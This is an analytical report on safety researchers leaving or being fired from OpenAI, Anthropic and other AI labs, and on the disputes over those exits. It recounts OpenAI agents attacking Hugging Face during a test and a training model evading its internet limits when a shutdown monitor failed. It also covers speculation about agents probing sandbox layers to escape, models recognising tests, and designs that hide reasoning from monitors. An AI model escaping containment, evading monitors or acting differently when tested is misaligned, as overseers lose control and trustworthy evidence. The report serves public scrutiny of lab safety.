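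The bill would cover more people than SB 53 does, including former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of security lapses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, of breaches of federal law, and of a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The last category matters most for safety researchers because it does not depend on a crime, and the bill has no 50-casualty threshold. But the reporter must have a specific danger in mind. Kokotajlo's loss of trust in OpenAI's leaders and Leike's complaint about "shiny products" would be hard to fit into that category because both were judgements about the company's character and priorities.

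The bill's prospects are uncertain. It will expire if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027, when Democrats will take over the Senate (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). Someone would then have to reintroduce it. Protection could also come through a larger package. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, includes whistleblower provisions, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The draft would also suspend state regulation of AI development for three years, which may be harder to agree on than the whistleblower protection.

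## Exits from OpenAI's policy, readiness and safety-reporting staff since late 2024

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024. He had joined the company in 2018 and had previously run its policy research. OpenAI had already dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers by then, and he complained about the limits on current employees. His team advised on how well the company, and everyone else, could cope with AI that does most human work. It focused on what companies and governments would have to do once such a system existed, while the Superalignment researchers had worked on aligning it.

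### Miles Brundage's reasons

In a Substack essay dated 23 October, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its researchers' work from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on all the subjects he thought important. He accepted that a company may restrict what its staff publish, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy, but had come to find the restrictions too tight. He also wanted to be less biased. He wrote that people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake, and thought the debate needed more voices from outside it.

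Brundage's best-known statement was that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He added that he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree, and that whether the labs and the world were on course to be ready in time was a separate question. The statement is therefore milder than it sounds, since nobody had AGI in October 2024 and a company can hardly be faulted for not having finished its preparations. Still, Brundage thought the remaining gaps were large enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

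Brundage also explained why he expected labs to do too little about safety, in a passage that Fortune (2024) quoted. He argued that a company's interests differ from society's, and that no company can check how careful its rivals are, so each assumes the others are cutting corners and feels pressure to do the same. He said that he did not mean OpenAI in particular, so his exit counts as a general warning, whereas Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities. If Brundage is right, replacing the leaders of one lab would change little. He has since founded an institute that promotes independent audits of frontier labs.

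### Weng, Ngo, Campbell and Adler

Four more people left within about six weeks of Brundage's essay. The most senior was Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety, who had built up OpenAI's safety systems team. She wrote that after seven years she was ready to "reset and explore something new", and praised her team. She later joined Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI.

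Richard Ngo, a governance researcher who had worked under Brundage for three years, called Brundage's departure a natural time to leave. His message to colleagues was at most a mild protest. He said there was no single main reason for leaving. He wanted to do independent research on more philosophical subjects, but he also had unanswered questions about the events of the previous year, which had made it harder to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long run.

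Rosie Campbell had also worked with Brundage on AGI readiness. In the Substack post that TweakTown covered, she wrote that she could pursue safe and beneficial AGI better from outside, now that he had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. The loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture unsettled her. She also asked her colleagues to consider that OpenAI's current approach to safety might not be enough for the much more powerful systems it expected within the decade. Robinson made a very similar argument two years later, citing actual failures.

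Steven Adler, who worked on dangerous-capability tests and product-launch safety, left OpenAI in mid-November 2024 after four years. He did not explain his departure publicly until late January 2025, when he wrote on X that the pace of AI development terrified him. Fortune reported that he called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" because no lab had solved alignment and racing made a solution in time less likely. He thought that even a responsible lab would feel forced to speed up if others cut corners, an argument close to Brundage's. He has kept writing about AI safety.

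All five were safety staff, if policy and governance work counts as safety work. Ngo and Campbell both left partly because Brundage had, and Weng did not criticize OpenAI, so the five exits are not five separate judgments of the company.

### From economics to robotics

Tom Cunningham, an economist in OpenAI's economic research group, resigned in September 2025. The group had been part of Brundage's team until shortly before Brundage left, when OpenAI moved it under a new chief economist. In December 2025, Wired reported that Cunningham had told colleagues in a parting message of a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm. Wired's sources said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings on the economic harm AI might do. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in a memo that OpenAI should build solutions as well as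 publish research on hard subjects.

Cunningham was not on the safety staff and his complaint was about research integrity, so his exit meets neither test for a safety departure. It is included because he, like Brundage a year earlier, was unhappy with what OpenAI would let its researchers publish, although the two held different jobs.

Andrea Vallone was clearly on the safety staff. She led research on how ChatGPT should respond to people who show signs of mental distress or emotional dependence on it. She left at the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic in January, where she works on alignment under Jan Leike. She did not publicly criticise OpenAI. Gizmodo listed her among the company's departed safety leaders and compared the job to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band whose drummers keep dying. "Safety leader" is a broad label, though, and Leike, Brundage and Vallone did three different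 jobs.

In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig announced in the New York Times that she had resigned from OpenAI over advertising. She was a research scientist with a background in economics and was not on the safety staff. According to Tech Brew, she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's and called what users have told ChatGPT an unprecedented "archive of human candor". OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and to keep them from influencing answers. Hitzig expected it to abandon these promises later because advertising revenue would give it strong incentives to do so, though she did not say that it was already breaking them.

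Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026, days after the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation than they got. OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This did not fully answer her main objection, that the company had announced the deal before defining the guardrails. She was not on the safety staff, but her protest resignation counts as a safety departure because of the reason she gave.

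More people with safety or ethics in their titles left that summer. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced in July that he was leaving, some months after OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics and reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, left less than a year after joining, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*.

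### David Robinson's resignation

Of the staff who left, David Robinson published the fullest argument for resigning, in an Atlantic essay of 3 October 2026 titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He admitted in its opening lines, which Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reproduces, that announcements like his had become something of a cliché.

David Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. Reports differ on whether he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework or only helped with it. He isn't a programmer or a data scientist, and his team relied on engineers to explain what a model could do and what might go wrong. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* reports that he arrived in 2023 sceptical of both AI enthusiasts and doomsayers, and left no longer sure that the warnings of catastrophe were wrong. His work makes him a good witness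 to how OpenAI prepares a launch, but he has less authority on how soon a model might escape human control. He has been tentative on that question, saying only that he thinks such dangers are still "a little ways out" in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

### Why he expects failures to grow

Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a model, watches for problems and improves its safeguards in response. OpenAI has long argued that real use exposes flaws that tests miss, and that gradual releases give society time to adapt while the stakes are low. Robinson agrees that this worked for chatbots, whose bad answers do harm mainly when somebody acts on them. An agent can do harm directly because it takes actions itself.

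Robinson argues that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). This is nearly true by definition, since a company that learns from failures has to have some. His more important claim is that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, even if no one becomes more careless. If an engineer misconfigures the sandbox, the sealed environment in which a lab tests its models, the consequences depend on what the model inside can do. Robinson imagines agents that work like teams of hackers, never sleep, and hold hospital computers for ransom.

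Finally, Robinson argues that some failures may not allow a second attempt. According to *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, from the Israeli outlet Globes, he cites Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board and has warned that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control. If so, a lab cannot rely on fixing its mistakes afterwards. It needs "something much closer to perfection the first time", as Robinson is quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

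Robinson's evidence comes from three incidents. The first is the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. In the second, after OpenAI had tightened its security, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. In the third, wrong settings accidentally disabled some of Anthropic's safeguards. The companies had already disclosed all three, so Robinson added only an insider's opinion that such incidents are typical of the industry, given how fast and flexibly people work. His confidentiality agreement may well have prevented him from offering more.

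These episodes support his claim about periodic failures well, because OpenAI repaired its defences after July and they failed again in a different way. They are poor evidence that failures are growing, because the first OpenAI incident involved hundreds of agents and the second involved one model, and two incidents could not establish a trend anyway. His claim that failures are growing rests on reasoning about what more capable systems could do, which seems sound but gives little indication of how fast the danger is rising.

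The incidents also don't match the practice he blames. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the later incident happened in training, so neither began with a product release. The trial and error failed in how OpenAI ran models internally, and a more cautious release schedule would not have prevented either incident. This arguably makes his wider complaint about culture more serious, since outsiders can at least decline to use a released product.

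### The comparison with nuclear plants

Robinson wants labs to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. In the interview carried by WBOI, he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, but the plane is still safe because other checks keep that mistake from causing an accident.

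The value of layered checks depends on whether they fail independently. If three checks each miss one fault in a hundred and fail independently, about one fault in a million gets past all three. If a single wrong setting can disable all three at once, they protect little better than one check. OpenAI's incident with the model in training was a partial success by this standard, because the automatic shutdown failed but the alert to staff worked.

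The comparison is weakest where the model itself is the problem. Unlike a reactor, a capable agent might look for gaps in its containment, trying one layer after another until it finds a way through. Whatever gets it past one layer might help with the next, so the failures would no longer be independent. Robinson seems to recognise this. He told the interviewer that an AI might become better at escaping a sandbox than people are at keeping it in, and that people would then have to rely on its wanting to do the right thing.

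His two proposals reflect this split. He wants labs to draw more on safety expertise from other fields, and before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, he wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." That is true of redundancy but not of alignment, which no nuclear engineer knows how to do. Labs could start on the first proposal at once, while the second, taken literally, means halting work on more capable models for an unknown length of time.

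Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, which is sympathetic to Robinson, notes that other industries also learned much of what they know about safety from disasters that killed thousands of people. Labs can apply those lessons without repeating the disasters, but only to the kinds of failure those industries have already seen.

### Doubts about his motives

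Robinson said he could have stayed and fought for changes in staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues were always too busy with the next project. He concluded that the incentive to be careful had to come partly from outside. He hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention, according to PlayTech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, and said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Some critics have alleged that public resignations from AI labs are part of a coordinated campaign for government intervention, which the people accused deny. Hiring a publicist shows that Robinson planned his exit carefully, but it is poor evidence of such a campaign.

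凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese report, cites a commenter who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much equity they held and how much they had sold. The request is reasonable, because someone who still owns a large stake is criticising the company against their own financial interest, while someone who has sold has less to lose. But a critic's equity has no bearing on technical questions such as whether a sandbox has enough layers.

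### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not dispute Robinson's account of the incidents. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He said improvements included tighter security in research and testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring.

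There is evidence for the claim about slowing down. Days before Robinson's essay, OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and it had also paused training of its most advanced models. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken* reports that the company had also notified more than 100 organisations about rogue agent activity. The cancellation is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour, because internal tests found the problem before customers could.

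The pause in training and the notifications are less helpful, since both followed failures. Robinson criticises this cycle of stopping after an incident, fixing the controls and starting again. The assurance that models will not outgrow OpenAI's ability to manage them may be a sincere statement of intent, but it is hard to accept as a description of 2026, when by the company's own disclosures they had done so at least twice.

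It is also unclear how OpenAI would know when a model had become too capable to manage. The company's Preparedness Framework is meant for judging this, but in August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's work among other teams. OpenAI told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team and that the research leaders in each area reported to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). OpenAI could answer Robinson more directly by publishing which independent safeguards separate a model in training from the internet, and how often each has failed in testing.

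## Dismissals of safety researchers and the disputes over them

David Robinson chose to leave OpenAI at about the same time as the company dismissed three of its safety researchers. The company and the dismissed researchers still dispute the reason. Earlier dismissals at Google and OpenAI led to similar disputes. The company typically cites misconduct, such as mishandling documents, and the researcher replies that they were dismissed for something they said. Both can be right, since an employer may dismiss one person for a breach of the rules that it tolerates from another. The dispute then depends on whether the company would have dismissed a less outspoken employee for the same conduct.

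### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

In late 2020 Google's managers asked Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and had gone to internal reviewers only a day before it was due. He said that Gebru had set conditions for staying, that Google had not met them, and that it had accepted her decision to resign.

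Gebru said she had not resigned. By her account, she asked who had objected to the paper and offered to agree on a leaving date after her holiday if Google refused to tell her. She published part of the reply, in which a manager accepted her resignation but wanted her to leave sooner because of an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues. "Dismissal" seems the better word, because Google chose the date for a reason unrelated to her conditions, although she might have resigned a few weeks later anyway.

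Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, in February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. Axios had reported in January that she used a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. If so, Google and Mitchell were probably describing the same act, which Google considered a security breach and she considered collecting evidence. Google did not say publicly which files she took, or whether it would have dismissed someone who copied them for a different reason.

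### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov at OpenAI

When OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, it did not publicly say what they had leaked. In July a spokeswoman told the New York Times that OpenAI appreciated the security concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, but that these had not led to his departure.

Aschenbrenner had given a much longer account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the month before. He said that in 2023 he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security badly inadequate to protect its secrets from foreign governments. He said he shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders, then sent it to board members after a serious security incident a few weeks later. According to him, OpenAI then gave him a formal warning, and when it dismissed him, it said the memo was a major reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

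Leopold Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document on the safety and security measures that AGI would require. He said he had removed anything sensitive and sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice at OpenAI. The Free Press Journal reports that he called it a benign brainstorming document. When he asked what was confidential in it, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public, and OpenAI's announced July 2027 deadline for Superalignment partly supports him.

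In its comment to the Times, OpenAI confirmed that Aschenbrenner raised security concerns, but not that it warned him for taking them to the board. Neither the memo nor the brainstorming document is public, so outsiders can't check how sensitive they were. Izmailov has said far less than Aschenbrenner about his dismissal. Aschenbrenner's account of his memo is not evidence of why OpenAI dismissed Izmailov, though people often mention the two dismissals together.

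### Ryan Beiermeister

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January. Her team wrote rules for how people may use the company's products, so she counts as safety staff under the wide definition. According to the Journal, OpenAI told her she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said publicly that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

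The Journal's sources said Beiermeister had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic conversations. They said she worried about its effect on users and doubted that OpenAI could keep it away from teenagers. Her opposition gives her account some support, but many executives oppose a product and keep their jobs. The personnel complaint would decide the matter, but OpenAI has a fair reason to keep it private, since publishing it would also expose the colleague who complained.

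### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni specialised in chain-of-thought monitorability, the extent to which people can tell from a model's written reasoning what it is about to do. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, they led a paper urging AI companies to preserve it, with Jasmine Wang as a co-author. At OpenAI, Korbak was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni also worked on. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, more than a thousand lab employees signed a petition for pacing, including 394 from OpenAI.

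OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three people. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Standard. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

The three published their defence on 8 October. OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", Financial Express reported. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. This implies that OpenAI did not think the three had made good-faith mistakes, which is a serious accusation to make without giving details.

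OpenAI told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). It told NPR that the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). It did not say which policies, or which of the three had broken them. Zvi accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons for saying so little. He also suggests that it may have learned from Aschenbrenner's case, where giving an explicit reason made it look worse.

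### The researchers' letter

Korbak, Wang and Balesni begin their defence in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by denying that they were the source of a leak. On 1 September, The Information had reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. The three write that they do not know who leaked this and that they had no motive to do so, because the article undermined their attempt to get AI companies to agree on limits to such designs.

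The argument from motive is only moderately strong. A researcher who feared hard-to-monitor models might also have wanted the public to hear about one. But a company that believes its rivals have already adopted a technique has less reason to avoid using it, so the article could well have damaged their negotiations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused and worried publicly that it could start a race to build models nobody can monitor.

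The letter's authors do not believe that their contact with outsiders ever went beyond what their jobs required. They write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was still making its policies while it went on. They say Korbak "made every effort" to follow those policies as they stood at the time, which is weaker than saying that he broke none of them. The careful wording may be honest, since it is hard to be certain of having obeyed rules that were changing.

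Balesni was working on the agreement between companies to keep models monitorable, which required him to talk to people at other organisations. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang's case concerns an executive's email account, which OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it. IT did not do so, and her phone showed the executive's messages mixed with her own. In September she accidentally opened a sensitive message from the executive's account, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

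The three also reject a rumour inside OpenAI about the sharing of a "board-level memo". They write that OpenAI never raised the rumour with them and that it is based on a mistaken assumption. They deny telling the press about their dismissals.

They end the letter by recommending that OpenAI let outside safety auditors work inside the company with access like an employee's, as Altman had promised on 12 September. They also want it to avoid designs that make models harder to monitor, and to keep allowing open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. In a staff memo the day before the letter became public, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. Zvi points out that OpenAI would have said the same whether or not it meant it. In November OpenAI signed agreements with outside assessors. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,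 the three consider these agreements a retreat from Altman's promise.

All three have also described the reasons OpenAI gave for dismissing them. Korbak said OpenAI cited the way he had communicated with METR and gave him nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI cited the executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI actually dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

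In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that these reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed for each person even though OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The reasons are weak, at least by the researchers' own accounts. The differences seem to be weaker evidence of a pretext, because Korbak's and Balesni's reasons are nearly the same and only Wang's clearly differs. A single investigation that questions several people can also easily find a different problem with each.

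### The phone and Signal inquiry

The Wall Street Journal published a longer account on 22 October, which Hindustan Times reprinted in full as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It combines OpenAI's suspicions with the researchers' recollections, and much of it remains unproven.

OpenAI's suspicions centred on Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Over the summer he had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that reason for longer without writing down as many steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that the copy he sent Greenblatt contained no company secrets.

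Greenblatt also had a formal role in the Hugging Face investigation, because METR had hired him to help analyse records of the agents' actions. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The extent of METR's access had already caused friction at OpenAI. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak says he warned that METR would see too little.

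According to the Journal, OpenAI opened its leak inquiry within weeks of The Information's article. In September its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings at 2 p.m.

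OpenAI had reasonable grounds to investigate. The design of its models is among its most valuable secrets, and The Free Press Journal notes that police had recently arrested a man accused of bugging an OpenAI meeting room. Anthropic, which is friendlier to METR, also told its staff not to share model architectures when it gave METR employee-like access in October. It is much less clear that what OpenAI found justified three dismissals.

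All three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source and says he never gives such information to reporters. Even if true, his denial does not settle the dispute, because someone at OpenAI could have told him more than company policy allowed without his passing it on. OpenAI also now says its objections went beyond the leak.

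Balesni and Korbak say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as one reason for dismissing them. A company spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They do limit what a stolen phone reveals, but the deleted messages might have shown whether he was telling the truth, so the precaution hurt his defence. The researchers do not mention the phones or Signal in their letter. OpenAI may have had them in mind when it referred to a breach of trust "beyond" the letter, but it has not said so.

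The Journal's article makes the case against Wang seem less clear. She said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email, while the spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. Both statements could be true if the company objected to what she opened or what she did with it. Wang says she opened the sensitive email by mistake and told nobody else what was in it.

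The timing is consistent with the researchers' theory of retaliation but does not prove it. All three had publicly expressed alarm about AI in September. Balesni wrote on 10 September that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and the next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does but very happy to be allowed to say so. But hundreds of their colleagues had signed the petition for pacing, and OpenAI did not dismiss them all, so public criticism alone does not explain well why it chose these three. Their contact with outside evaluators distinguishes them better, although that would also fit OpenAI's claim that they mishandled information.

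After the Journal's article appeared, Balesni wrote that part of him wished the explanation was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. That explanation seems at least as plausible as a deliberate purge. It would be little comfort to the remaining researchers, though, because mistakenly dismissing people for talking to auditors may discourage such conversations about as much as doing so on purpose.

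### Congress and the courts

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October, concerned that OpenAI had fired "apparent whistleblowers" for sharing information with an outside safety group (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They asked Altman to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November and promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

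The lawmakers, citing the New York Times, added that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep releases on schedule. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August. This makes OpenAI look careless and not very forthcoming, but it doesn't show that the company punished the employees for their warnings.

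The questions about what the three shared are the right ones, but a letter from individual members of Congress, unlike a committee subpoena, cannot force a company to answer. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

No lawsuit, agency complaint or settlement over the October dismissals appears to have become public by late November 2026. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem at every major lab. The suit doesn't concern the dismissals, but it could produce relevant evidence, because Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation and lawyers may want to question them.

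### The evidence that would settle such a dispute

Outsiders judging one of these cases have to rely on two interested parties. The company holds most of the records and can cite privacy, trade secrets or the risk of a lawsuit as reasons not to publish them. The researcher can speak more freely but may be unable to show that a document was harmless without revealing its contents. A court could examine the records, but many employment disputes end in private arbitration or a confidential settlement, so outsiders tend to judge by reputation. Zvi says that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the October dismissals believed the researchers, given the company's record. Reputation is a reasonable starting point, but it is weak evidence of what Korbak wrote to Greenblatt.

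Some of the open questions should be fairly easy to answer from records. Email logs should show how often Wang opened the executive's messages, which would help distinguish an accident from a habit. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, so there is probably a message from whoever gave permission. Comparing the proposal he sent with the internal version would show whether he had removed the secrets. For Korbak, the most useful document would be the policy on talking to METR that applied on the day of each conversation. His Slack messages presumably survive, even if some of his Signal messages do not.

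These records would show whether the three broke OpenAI's rules, but not whether OpenAI dismissed them for that reason. American courts often judge the reason for a dismissal by asking whether the employer's explanation has changed and whether it treated similar employees alike. OpenAI has added to its explanation but has not clearly changed it, since it still blames the handling of sensitive information. How it treated similar employees would be more revealing. If other people on the Hugging Face investigation also used Signal to talk to outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated Korbak and Balesni differently. If it had already dismissed employees with no history of raising safety concerns for the same conduct, the researchers' theory would look much weaker.

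## Departures from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Until 2026, most of the researchers who publicly accused a frontier lab of neglecting safety had worked at OpenAI. Anthropic had long presented itself as the lab most concerned about AI's dangers, and Nolan noted in September that it had largely escaped such criticism. Three of its employees left in 2026 and criticised it, each more specifically than the one before. Google DeepMind also lost several researchers, some over military work and some over the direction of the whole industry. People who worked on safety at xAI have rarely spoken critically under their own names, and those at Meta have done so even less.

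### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma's last day at Anthropic was 9 February 2026. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he had joined in 2023 and led the Safeguards Research team since the company formed it early in 2025. In his farewell letter, which he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he said he had achieved what he wanted to at the company. He had studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell people what they want to hear. He had also built defences against bioterrorists' use of AI and written one of the first safety cases.

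Most of the letter is affectionate. In its one critical passage, he wrote that he had seen many times how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in society and at Anthropic, where staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not say what the pressures were or what anyone had set aside. He hoped to take a poetry degree.

Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", and PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* suggested that Sharma should have let ChatGPT write it. Both had a point, but a footnote in the letter partly explains the vagueness. In it, Sharma wrote that he had discussed the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one on planning for "ambiguous and high-risk worlds" and one on strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through internal transparency and accountability. He said he would like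 to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevented him.

The second title suggests that he wanted Anthropic to be more open with its own staff. He may have partly succeeded, since he also said he was especially proud of his recent work on internal transparency. Without the documents, nobody outside the company can tell whether he left because Anthropic had rejected his proposals or because he was tired and wanted to write. Anthropic could release the documents, with any secrets removed, if it thought they would reassure people.

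Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise 15 days after Sharma left. He may well have known that the change was coming, but he did not mention it in his letter, and his general unease about values is too little evidence to assume that he resigned over one policy.

Several colleagues left at about the same time without any such message. PC Gamer names Harsh Mehta, Behnam Neyshabur and Dylan Scandinaro, and says they all seemed to be staying in or near the AI industry. Scandinaro, a safety researcher, left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness, the reverse of Leike's move. Judged by job title, his exit is as much a safety departure as Sharma's, but it attracted far less attention because he made no public complaint.

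### Jacob Coxon's two charges

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematics graduate, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to a Wall Street Journal interview relayed by Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. In a seven-post thread on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself and surpass people.

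He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly.

Coxon knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic, where he had spent only four months. His complaint about OpenAI concerns what his colleagues took to heart, which is hard to check. Hundreds of OpenAI employees were worried enough to sign the July petition for pacing, but he said only "many" and OpenAI employs thousands, so his complaint could still be accurate.

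Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about the future because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also told the Journal that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the industry slowed down together.

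Coxon seems to have thought that Anthropic was already acting irresponsibly by joining the race, however careful it was about each step. In the full thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he called this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. He wrote that trying to align such systems in a hurry should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists.

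That is an argument about ethics and strategy, and an outsider could have made it. Coxon published no test result or memo to support it. His time inside the labs matters more for his claim that executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in public but admit in private to being afraid. CTech quotes him as insisting the fear is "not a marketing stunt". He also told Mills that models now know when they are being tested and think about it, calling this "a daily fact of working with these AIs". This observation is more useful to outsiders, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

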